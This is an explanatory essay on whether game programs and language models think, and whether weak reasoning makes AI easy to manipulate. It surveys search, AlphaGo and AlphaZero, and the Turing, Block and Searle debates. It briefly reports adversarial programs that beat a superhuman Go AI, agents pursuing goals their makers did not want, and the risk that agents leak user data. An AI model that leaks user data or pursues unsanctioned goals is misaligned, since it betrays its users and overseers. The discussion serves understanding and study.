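# Do current computer systems think, and does a lack of reasoning make AI easy to manipulate?

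## How chess programs, Go programs and language models choose their outputs

Computer programs have played chess better than the human world champion since the late 1990s, and they reached the same point in Go around 2016. Since then, developers have applied language models to essays, software and mathematics. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights. Developers train it by adjusting those weights, first so that it predicts text and then so that it answers questions and takes actions. People still disagree about whether any of these systems thinks. They also disagree about whether a lack of reasoning makes a system easy to manipulate, meaning that someone can use inputs that exploit its weaknesses to make it act against its own goal or its user's.

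A lack of reasoning seems to make a program easy to manipulate. A player who judges positions only by how they look, without working out what follows from a move, can't notice that a tempting move loses. An opponent who learns which positions look better than they are can then set them up on purpose. The best-known case is in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program that wins more than 97% of its games against a Go program stronger than any human, although amateurs beat the attacker. In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, the programmer Bram Cohen blames a lack of logic. He says Go programs have superb intuition about positions and superb short-range calculation, but no way for the calculation to correct the intuition. Judging whether he is right requires some knowledge of what the programs compute.

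### Search and evaluation

Most chess and Go programs both search, working through possible moves and replies before choosing a move, and evaluate, estimating how good a position is without looking further ahead. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, Plaat (2026) traces this combination to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing around 1950. Turing had no machine able to run his chess program, so he carried out its instructions by hand, reportedly at about half an hour a move.

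A small example shows what search adds. A player must choose between move A and move B, and the opponent then replies. After A, one reply leads to a position worth +3 to the player and the other to a position worth −5. After B, the two replies lead to positions worth +1 and 0. A player who ignores the fact that the opponent chooses the reply sees the +3 and picks A. A player who assumes the best reply counts A as −5 and B as 0, and picks B:

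value = max( min(+3, −5), min(+1, 0) ) = max(−5, 0) = 0

Programmers call this rule minimax because it takes the minimum where the opponent moves and the maximum where the player moves. It applies at any depth.

In noughts and crosses a program can follow every line to the end of the game, and then the numbers at the bottom are simply wins, draws and losses. Chess does not allow this. With *b* possible moves in each position and games *d* moves long, the tree has about *b* to the power *d* endings, which for chess means roughly 35 to the power 80 and for Go 250 to the power 150. So the program stops early and lets its evaluation supply the numbers. A conventional chess evaluation is a weighted sum,

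h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s),

where *s* is the position, each *f* measures some feature of it (the pieces left on the board, their freedom to move, the safety of the king) and each *c* says how much that feature counts. Such a sum is quick to compute and blind to what happens next. It can rate a position highly one move before the queen falls. Search catches the loss of the queen, but cannot get by without evaluation either, since a search that stops in the middle of a game would otherwise have nothing to compare.

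Programs can also skip much of the tree and still get the same answer. Suppose that in the example the program examines B first and finds that B guarantees 0. It then examines A and finds the reply worth −5. It can reject A without examining any other replies, because the opponent can choose that one. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. A tree with ten moves per position and a depth of six has a million final positions. By a formula that Plaat gives, the program needs to examine only 1,999 of them in the best case.

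### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, the classic case of this design, evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to the company's history *Deep Blue*. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in 1996. In May 1997 an improved version won the rematch 3½–2½, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Its designers built the evaluation by hand and put it into 480 special-purpose chips. Grandmasters prepared a library of openings, and a database covered endings with only a few pieces left. Because people had written the evaluation explicitly, they could also add rules directly, of the form "if this position occurs, do that" (Scientific American, *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*).

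Kasparov's plan for his match against Deep Blue bears on whether computers are easy to manipulate. Chess players then believed that computers dealt well with open threats but had no long-range strategy and tended to capture any unprotected piece immediately. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a history of the match, describes how Kasparov therefore adopted an "anticomputer" style and offered a pawn as bait in the second game. Deep Blue did not take the pawn and continued its attack. Kasparov, shaken, resigned a position that people following the game online soon showed he could have drawn. After the match, IBM gave him the machine's logs, which disappointed him because they listed the lines of play the computer had considered but not the reason for its choice among them. People disputed from the start what Deep Blue's victory proved about machine thought.

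### The rules of Go

The same approach did not succeed in Go for almost twenty years, and a few of the game's rules explain both that delay and the later defeats of Go programs. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a group stays on the board as long as at least one neighbouring point is empty. When the opponent fills the last empty neighbouring point, the whole group comes off the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

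An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. If a black group has one eye and White has filled every empty point around the outside, White can play into the eye, the group's last empty neighbouring point, and capture the group. If the group has two eyes, White would have to fill both at once, but White can place only one stone per turn. A white stone in the first eye would capture nothing, because the second eye is still open, and would have no empty point beside it. Go players call a group with two eyes alive, because the opponent can never capture it. Much of the fighting in Go concerns groups that do not have two eyes yet. When two such groups enclose each other, each side races to fill the other's empty neighbouring points first, and a good player counts those points before deciding where to play.

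Material is a useful measure of who is ahead in chess but a poor one in Go, where a stone can matter a hundred moves after it is played. Programmers never found a quick formula for judging a Go position, and Go programs designed like chess programs remained at the level of average amateurs.

### AlphaGo and one round of its search

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, replaced the hand-built formula with neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two main ones. The policy network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from that position.

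The team first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games played on an internet server. It learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen before. The team then trained a copy of the network through self-play, in which it played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. The improved copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move, while the network used no search and chose each move in a single pass.

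The value network was harder to train. When trained on complete human games, it memorised their results, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by training it on 30 million new positions from self-play, each from a different game. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the networks to choose which lines of play to explore. It mainly explores the lines they rate as promising and averages what it finds there. It builds a tree of positions in rounds, called visits, so more visits per move mean more search. In AlphaGo, a single visit went as follows.

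The program starts at the current position and walks down the tree it has built so far. At each position it takes the move *a* with the largest sum

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q is the average result of earlier visits to that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of earlier visits. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability and few visits. A move with a probability of 0.40 and three visits gets a bonus in proportion to 0.40/4, or 0.10. A move with a probability of 0.10 and no visits gets the same bonus. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program can add it, and the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves available there. The program then evaluates the new position. AlphaGo did this by giving equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result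 of playing the game out to the end with a crude, very fast move-picker. Finally, the program adds one visit to every move along the path and updates each move's average with the result. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

Where the opponent is to move, Monte Carlo tree search picks replies that are good for the opponent, so its average moves toward the minimax value as visits accumulate. In the example above, equal attention to both replies would rate move A at −1, although a competent opponent makes it −5. But the reply worth −5 soon gets most of the visits. After nine visits to that reply and one to the other, the average is −4.2 and still falling. Minimax considers every reply down to its chosen depth, and discards one only when it provably cannot affect the result. Monte Carlo tree search, however, can leave a strong reply almost unexplored if the policy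 network gives it a tiny probability, and the average barely reflects the danger until that reply gets more visits. Silver and colleagues found a hint of this in tests. AlphaGo searched better with the network trained to imitate human moves than with the stronger self-play network, presumably, they write, because humans select a more varied set of promising moves.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. Against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In the one game Lee won, he played a brilliant 78th move. DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, gives the chance of anyone playing that move as 1 in 10,000. A search that follows a policy network is liable to neglect such unlikely moves, although one game is weak evidence of this.

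### AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero

The next versions did not train on human games. DeepMind (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used one network instead of two and took only the stones on the board as input. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and called the result AlphaZero. It starts from random play and is given only the rules.

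AlphaZero's training is a loop between the network and the search. For a given position the network outputs move probabilities *p* and an expected result *v*. Monte Carlo tree search uses both, and the share of visits that each move receives forms a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than *p* because it reflects some looking ahead. The program plays the game to its end and records the result *z* as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to make this quantity small (a further term, left out here, keeps the weights from growing too large):

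(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first part pulls the estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's initial assessment of a position towards the one the search reached. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network a better target. The network therefore learns some of what the search finds, which is one reason it is hard to separate such a program's calculation from its intuition.

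AlphaZero became stronger at chess than Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Starting in 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced most of its hand-built evaluation with a small neural network.

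DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so most outside research uses two similar open programs, whose networks anyone can download and study from the inside. One is KataGo, which Wang and colleagues called the strongest publicly available Go program when they attacked it. They estimated that its network alone, with no search, plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe, that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans, and that with ten million visits it far surpasses them. During training, KataGo's network also learns to predict some things that play no part in choosing a move, such as which player will end up owning each point of the board. The other program is Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, which plays chess. Volunteers donated the computing time for its self-play games, and in 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship,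 the main contest between chess programs.

### Language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The system picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next token. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. This produces a system that continues documents. They then train it on examples of good answers, and on ratings of its own answers, until it responds to requests. A language model ordinarily has no separate search program, so a single run is a little like AlphaGo's policy network playing without search. Each produces a set of probabilities for the next step in one pass.

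A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. To multiply 17 by 24, it may write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Each run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform. But the text the model writes becomes input to the next run, so results can build on one another over thousands of tokens.

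Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. In the basic recipe, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with tests. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more probable and that of failures less so. Nobody has to write out the steps, and habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach can develop simply because attempts that contain them succeed more often. As in self-play, the training signal comes from the outcome rather than from a human example. A longer chain of thought, like a larger number of visits, spends more computation on a single decision. However, a sentence in a chain of thought can be false, whereas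 a chess program's search applies the rules of chess exactly and so examines only lines that could occur on the board. Unless the model runs a program or uses some other outside check, its own later text is the only thing that might correct a false sentence.

All the leading general-purpose models of late 2026 can work in this way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer such models.

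## What it would mean for a machine to think

Two people can agree on every detail of how Deep Blue picked its moves and still disagree about whether it thought about them, often because they use the word "think" differently. Three senses of the word matter here, and a system could think in one sense without thinking in the others.

In the sense closest to everyday use, to think is to have conscious experience. Kasparov saw the board, felt the pressure of the match and considered his plans, and all this felt like something to him. Philosophers often mean having states that are about something. A belief that the bishop is in danger is about the bishop, and it is true or false depending on the position. They call this property intentionality, or "aboutness", and it has little to do with intending. Engineers tend to mean processing information in a way that guides behaviour flexibly, so that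 a system copes with situations nobody prepared it for. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* gives the example of an ant that learns to find its way home through a desert. The ant arguably behaves intelligently, whether or not it feels anything.

These properties can occur separately. Someone half asleep on a train may have plenty of experiences that don't guide any behaviour. Conversely, the Noema magazine essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* treats today's AI systems as arguably intelligent in some ways, and treats whether they could be conscious as a separate question.

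Deep Blue processed information with some flexibility, since it played well in positions that had never occurred before. Hardly anyone supposed that it felt anything, but philosophers disagreed about whether the symbols inside it were about chess. A person who says that Deep Blue thought, because it compared its options and chose a good one, and a person who says that it did not, because it had no experience, need not disagree about any fact. They may still disagree about whether information processing counts as thinking in a system that has neither experience nor symbols that are about anything. They may also disagree about whether such a system will eventually play or answer badly as a result. An opponent could exploit what the system lacks only if the lack leads to bad moves or bad answers.

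### Turing's test and Block's table

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version now called the Turing test, the judge has to tell a machine from a person.

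The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem whose answer is immediate checkmate with the rook, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After half a minute the imagined witness answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he later writes that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal it as a machine.

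Turing accepted that a machine could fail the imitation game and still think. It might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason, just as a person pretending to be a computer would lose by being slow at arithmetic. He argued that if a machine did play well, nobody would need to worry about this possibility.

Turing also answered the objection that a machine would have to feel something to think. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that, by that standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. People instead follow a polite convention that everyone thinks, and when a teacher wants to know whether a student understands a poem or has merely memorised remarks about it, the teacher asks questions. Turing imagined a machine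 that could explain why "a winter's day" would not work in place of "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line, and that could answer a follow-up question about Christmas. He doubted that Jefferson would call such a machine "an easy contrivance".

Questioning a machine can mislead people about whether it thinks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block pointed to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychiatrist by ranking key words. If a user types that their father is afraid of everybody, "father" outranks "everybody", and the program asks what else comes to mind about the father. The program is only about two hundred lines long, yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room in order to talk to it in private. A suspicious judge would have quickly recognized it as a program, but Block thought it silly to make whether a machine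 thinks depend on how gullible its judges are.

Block therefore took the judge out of the definition. In his improved version, a system is intelligent if it would give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He then imagined a machine that meets this standard without thinking. A typed conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways, so programmers could in principle write a sensible reply for every point in every conversation and store them all in a table. The machine would look up the conversation so far and print the stored reply, so all the intelligence in its answers would come from the programmers.

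Nobody could build Block's machine, which only retrieves stored answers. Even if a judge had only a million possible remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 10 to the power 60 possible sequences of ten remarks, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle. Two systems could then give the same answers in every conversation anyone might start, even though one was thinking and the other was only retrieving. On this argument, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind its behaviour. Block did not conclude that this processing must resemble a human's. He wrote that it would be crude chauvinism to call friendly Martians unintelligent if they turned out to have very different psychological mechanisms. At least one philosopher rejects the whole argument. *Behaviorism and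 psychologism* holds that something in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

The size of the table also makes Turing's test better evidence than Block's argument might suggest. A real system that converses sensibly about thousands of unforeseen things can't rely on lookup alone, because no actual table would be big enough. Good conversation is not the same as thinking, but it does rule out some of the simplest ways of faking it.

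In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, the philosopher Holger Lyre (2019) applied Block's objection to game programs. Lyre concludes that Deep Blue did not really play chess, because it searched a tree of moves using rules of thumb supplied by experts, and that the objection is much weaker against AlphaGo, which learned for itself. The verdict on Deep Blue seems too quick. Its opening library and endgame database were tables of Block's kind, but in between it calculated values for positions that no one had stored. Learning is also not what separates calculation from lookup, since a program could fill a table by learning, and people can write a program by hand that calculates.

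### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the Berkeley philosopher John Searle argued against "strong AI", his term for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. His argument applies to any program. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and he has a rule book in English for matching one set of shapes with another and for passing certain shapes back out. Without his knowing it, the sheets contain a story and some questions about it, and what he passes out are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the rules are so good, that his answers look just like those of a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's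 *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, some program gives an understanding of Chinese to whatever runs it.
2. Searle could run any such program and still understand no Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first only states what strong AI claims, so the argument depends mainly on the second, which the story of the room is meant to support. Searle later gave a more general version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out as a derivation from axioms. The axioms are that programs are purely formal, meaning that they handle symbols by their shape (syntax); that minds have contents, meaning that their states are about things (semantics); and that syntax is not enough for semantics. The conclusion is that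 running a program is not enough for having a mind.

On its face, Searle's Chinese room argument concerns aboutness, meaning whether the symbols a machine handles are about anything for the machine. But Searle equates genuine aboutness with conscious aboutness, so his argument also involves experience. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine. In his view an artificial machine might think too if it had the brain's causal powers, but it could not get them merely by running a program. The argument gives no reason to expect mistakes from the room, because its answers are assumed to be flawless.

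The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle responds by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, yet he still does not know that the story mentions a hamburger. Searle concludes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

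John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the memorised version supported Searle's opponents. His *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989) compares the man to a computer running one program that in turn runs another, as computers routinely do. On this view, the personality that the memorised rules produce knows Chinese, and the man's usual personality does not. Searle had already objected to this kind of reply, arguing that the part of him that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which, and that people who make this reply credit that part with understanding only because it gives the right answers.

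Searle infers that if the man does not understand, nothing inside him does, but this inference is unreliable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the philosopher Jack Copeland points out that something in a person's head may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball even though the person cannot solve them. Still, this flaw in Searle's argument does not show that Man2 exists. Showing that would require an account of what understanding is, which the thought experiment does not provide.

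### The chess room

In a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Searle applied the argument to Deep Blue. ImperialViolet's *Jon Searle* (2002), a hostile blog post, quotes the relevant passages. A man who does not know chess sits in a room and receives symbols that mean nothing to him but represent positions on a board. He looks up what to do in a book and passes more symbols out. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside say he understands chess. Searle says they are wrong, and would be just as wrong about any computer running the same program. Turing's hand-worked chess program had come close to this, since a person could follow its instructions without knowing the game.

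Kurzweil had written that Deep Blue "was indeed thinking through the implications of each move and countermove". Searle objected that it could not have been thinking about chess, because it had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for chess positions rather than baseball plays, dance steps or nothing at all. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he added that a pocket calculator gives the same answers to sums as he does, but without the conscious thoughts he has while doing them. Kurzweil answered, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," and argued that the man in the room is no more than a central processor.

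McCarthy had attacked an older form of the claim about baseball plays ten years earlier. In *Scientific American*, Searle had imagined the man in the Chinese room getting bored and treating the symbols as chess moves, while an onlooker takes them for stock-market predictions. Searle saw no limit to the number of such readings. McCarthy pointed out that this is a claim about texts, and that code-breakers know it to be false.

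A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another letter throughout a message. On its own, XQZ could mean "dog", "cat" or "the", but any guess about X has to work everywhere else X occurs. McCarthy says an English message of about twenty letters generally has only one solution. Chinese would need a longer text, though surely no more than a few hundred characters. Suppose someone reads a Chinese conversation as a market forecast and takes the character for "dog" to mean IBM. It must mean IBM every time it appears, and some of the characters around it already have meanings from earlier sentences, so the forecast soon stops making sense. Someone could invent a language in which the whole conversation is a forecast, but its description would be about as long as the conversation and would have to grow with it.

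This refutes the idea that long stretches of symbols have unlimited readings, but it leaves open whether the system itself understands the one reading that works. A code-breaker who solves a cipher already knows a language and much about the world, which raises the question of what supplies that knowledge in the room. McCarthy expected that only one assignment of beliefs and goals would account for the system's behaviour, and said that adding that the system "really has" them was optional. In his view, people have no better basis for crediting one another with beliefs.

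The objection is more damaging to the chess room than to the Chinese one. Lyre distinguishes the meaning a symbol has by referring to something in the world from the meaning it has through its role in a system of rules. The word "tree" refers to trees, which nobody could learn from grammar alone. A chess knight refers to nothing outside the game and is a knight because of how it may move and capture. Symbols that follow all the rules of chess can't equally well be baseball plays, because baseball does not have those rules, and any other game that did would be chess under another name. So Deep Blue's symbols arguably had all the meaning that chess pieces have. The man in the room instead lacks the knowledge that he is playing a game and that someone wants to win it.

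### The argument over Deep Blue's victory

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, argued in *Time* that Deep Blue has no mind, writing while its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov was still tied. People need their minds to do arithmetic, he says, but when a calculator does it, we conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind, and we should conclude the same about chess. He holds that an object that "wants nothing, fears nothing, enjoys nothing" cannot have a mind, and that Deep Blue plays chess for the same reason a toaster toasts. Gelernter also complains that technologists confuse thinking with solving problems. In his view, people are also thinking when they stare out of the window or dream, and emotion links one of their memories to the next.

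After the match another computer scientist, Drew McDermott (1997), agreed in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the machine was not really intelligent, but his reason was that its abilities were too narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. Many commentators said that it only searched "blindly" and did not understand positions, which McDermott calls a fallacy. He argues that any useful explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a single neuron is as blind as a chess chip. Suppose that a grandmaster's skill consists largely in comparing the position with 10,000 others from memory. The player notices only that the right comparison comes to mind, and people call it insight. If a computer did the same thing, everyone could see the laborious checking and would call it mechanical.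 McDermott writes that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying that an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He settled on calling the machine "a little bit" intelligent.

The comparison with flight works well if thinking is a way of processing information. To fly is to travel through the air under control, which is possible with flapping or fixed wings. The comparison would not persuade Gelernter, who holds that thinking is partly a matter of how things feel and could answer that an aeroplane flies without feeling anything. Block's table also limits the comparison, because it shows that something about how a machine reaches its results matters, even if a difference like flapping may not.

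The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in MIT Technology Review (2007), denying that Kasparov's method was so different from Deep Blue's. Kasparov's brain, he wrote, is "so far as we know, a massively parallel search engine" with excellent ways of not wasting time on unlikely moves. Kasparov could ignore huge parts of the tree of possible moves that Deep Blue had to work through. But neither could search everything, and both drew on earlier work, which Deep Blue got from its designers and Kasparov from coaches, books and past games. On this view, saying that Kasparov used intuition adds nothing, because it means only that he did not know how his good ideas came to him.

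Dennett is right that introspection is poor evidence about how a brain picks a chess move, but that doesn't show that the brain searches as Deep Blue did. McDermott, who makes the same point about introspection, thought that grandmasters probably do something else. Dennett's argument is mostly that nobody has described an alternative to computation of some kind. That is a reason to doubt that the human method is beyond machines, but a much weaker reason to think that it resembles Deep Blue's. Two methods that produce equally good moves may fail in very different positions.

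The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, took a middle position. He argued that Deep Blue did think about its moves, because no machine could play good chess by mindless enumeration and this one used real chess knowledge to choose among possibilities. But its intelligence was limited to a formal domain, where every position and move is well defined and nothing outside the board matters. It had no common sense, which van Gelder guessed might take machines centuries to acquire. Language models can now talk about almost anything, so the complaint about narrowness, which McDermott shared, is much weaker against them. Searle's and Gelernter's complaints still apply in full, because they never depended on anything that a machine failed to do.

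### Consciousness and goals in the dispute of 2026

The present argument is about the same two complaints. Turing predicted that by the year 2000 people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The blogger Andy Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, notes that many people are now warier of speaking this way, partly because they fear seeming to fall for the hype. Masley relies on a distinction that also comes from Block. Phenomenal consciousness is first-person experience, what it is like to be someone. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, and it can be fully described in the third person as a flow of information. Masley argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on either kind, and that where they do, they depend on access consciousness, which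 current models can reproduce. He does not claim that the models feel anything, or that they can do all the thinking that people can.

Masley denies that this is only a disagreement about words, because people draw conclusions from the claim that AI can't think. They infer that it won't discover anything new, that it can't plan and so isn't very dangerous, and above all that it will fail whenever it has to extend a line of reasoning to an unfamiliar case. These inferences switch between different senses of "thinking". For example, a lack of conscious experience does not imply an inability to plan unless planning requires such experience, which is the point in dispute. People can check the more specific predictions against what the systems do.

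In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane grants that AI agents have recently solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but he denies that they have minds. He argues that theories of consciousness ask what makes a mental state conscious while assuming that there is a mental state. He starts from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's view that mental states are always about something. In his view, perceiving or thinking about a thing means trying to pick out some part of the world, and trying requires a goal. A thermostat regulates the temperature without having the goal of regulating it, and a book contains words that refer to things without trying to refer to anything.

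AI agents do set themselves unexpected sub-goals while working on a task. Cochrane compares these to a footballer's aim of getting past a defender, which makes sense only as part of the larger aim of scoring. People supply the larger aims of AI systems, whereas living things generate their own because their mental activity arises from keeping themselves alive.

The step most open to challenge is the inference that if a thought is about something, the thinker must be trying to do something. People have many thoughts without trying to, such as noticing that it is raining. Cochrane answers that even passive seeing becomes a task once a person uses it to find their bearings, but a robot uses its camera for that too. He would say that the robot does so for someone else's purposes. It is less obvious why the origin of a purpose should determine whether the robot's map of a room is about the room.

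Nicholas Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, defends a more careful version of the contrast. Shea argues that organisms and AI agents both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But the purposes of current AI agents come from outside, even when an agent starts to pursue goals that its makers did not want. He thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own, which he does not tie to biology, and he already sees tiny hints of this. Granting that AI agents have purposes at all is an important concession for anyone who wants to use the argument against machine thought, since a system can pursue purposes well or badly even if they come from outside.

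### The sense on which manipulation turns

Manipulating a system means getting it to act against its own goal or its user's. The resulting failure is real even if a person supplied the goal. A Go program that loses from a winning position has failed at what its developers trained it to do, and an assistant that gives its user's password to a stranger has failed the user.

The relevant sense of thinking is therefore flexible information processing, meaning how a system turns input into action and how well that holds up in situations an opponent has chosen. Suppose that two Go programs perform exactly the same calculations and that one of them is somehow also conscious. They will make the same moves and fall into the same trap. Consciousness could improve a program's play only by changing its calculations, and researchers could look for the change there. Aboutness matters only in the modest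 sense that a program can be wrong about the board. It can rate a vulnerable group of stones as safe, and an attacker can exploit the error whether or not the rating means anything to the program.

Searle's room answers just as a Chinese speaker would, so someone trying to trick it with written questions will get exactly as far as they would with the speaker. Ease of manipulation depends on how a system would respond to every possible input, and Block's table could match a thinking system on every one. But no tester can try every input, so the inner workings matter in practice because they help predict which untried inputs will cause trouble.

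Turing admitted that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. Nor does anyone have to solve it before asking whether AI is easy to manipulate. Noema's *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter* observes that while the public looked for signs of inner experience in AI agents, security researchers were warning that the agents might leak personal information. Their warning would stand whatever anyone found out about experience. Being conscious also doesn't protect a chess player from manipulation. Dennett remarks that human players often try to intimidate or embarrass each other, and that this doesn't work on a computer, whereas Deep Blue's play had unnerved Kasparov into resigning too early.

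## Reasoning, and whether game programs do it

Critics most often say that game programs lack reasoning. Whether they are right depends on how reasoning is defined. On a weak definition, a system reasons when it reaches a conclusion or a choice through steps that each depend on the content of the earlier ones. For example, a traveller knows that the last train leaves at eleven, sees that it is half past eleven, and concludes that the train has gone. If the clock had shown half past ten, the traveller would have reached a different conclusion.

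The word "content" matters because every program runs in steps. A step has content if it carries information about the question, such as the fact that a certain reply loses the queen. The definition suggests testing a program by changing an intermediate result and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

### The taking condition

The weak definition includes some trains of thought that hardly look like reasoning. In *What is inference?* (2014), the philosopher Paul Boghossian describes a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The later thought depends on what the earlier one was about, yet the person has not inferred it. Boghossian explains that this is because the person does not take the fun to support the claim about suffering. He therefore proposes a stronger definition, the taking condition,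 under which a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it because of that.

Boghossian thinks the condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person could not infer it from them in one step. Without the proof, that person cannot take the axioms to support the theorem.

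His account covers reasoning about what is true and sets aside reasoning about what to do. It also concerns reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily, though perhaps quickly, as when someone remembers on waking that it rained and concludes that the streets are wet. Choosing a chess move is reasoning about what to do, so applying the condition to a chess program goes slightly beyond what the account covers. But the judgement that a move loses the queen is a conclusion about what is true, so it is the right sort.

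It is hard to explain what taking is. Suppose it is a further belief that if it rained, and rain makes the streets wet, then the streets are wet. If this belief joins the premises, the thinker has three premises instead of two, and must take all three to support the conclusion. That requires another belief, which becomes a fourth premise, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll published a version of this regress in 1895.

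Boghossian accepts that taking cannot be an extra premise, and considers whether a reasoner follows a rule instead. Suppose someone follows the rule of answering every email at once. On the intuitive account, this person notices that an email has arrived and infers from the rule that it needs an answer now. Explaining inference as rule-following is then circular, because following a rule already requires an inference. Boghossian responds by treating rule-following as unanalysable, and admits that this makes it hard to see what natural process inference could be.

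McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reject the condition. They point out that young children and animals seem to reason but probably lack the concept of one thing being a reason for another. They also distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion from merely treating them as if they did. A thinker who merely treats them this way moves from premises to conclusion as would be appropriate if the premises supported it, but need not represent that support. Others have tried to defend the condition. *Inference and the taking condition* proposes that taking is an aspect of believing something, not a separate belief, and Boghossian (2018) replies to his critics in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*.

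The regress shows that taking can't be one more premise, though it doesn't prove that people never meet the taking condition. There is no agreement on what else taking might be, so it is unclear what an engineer should look for when applying the condition to a machine.

### Endgame tables and classical search

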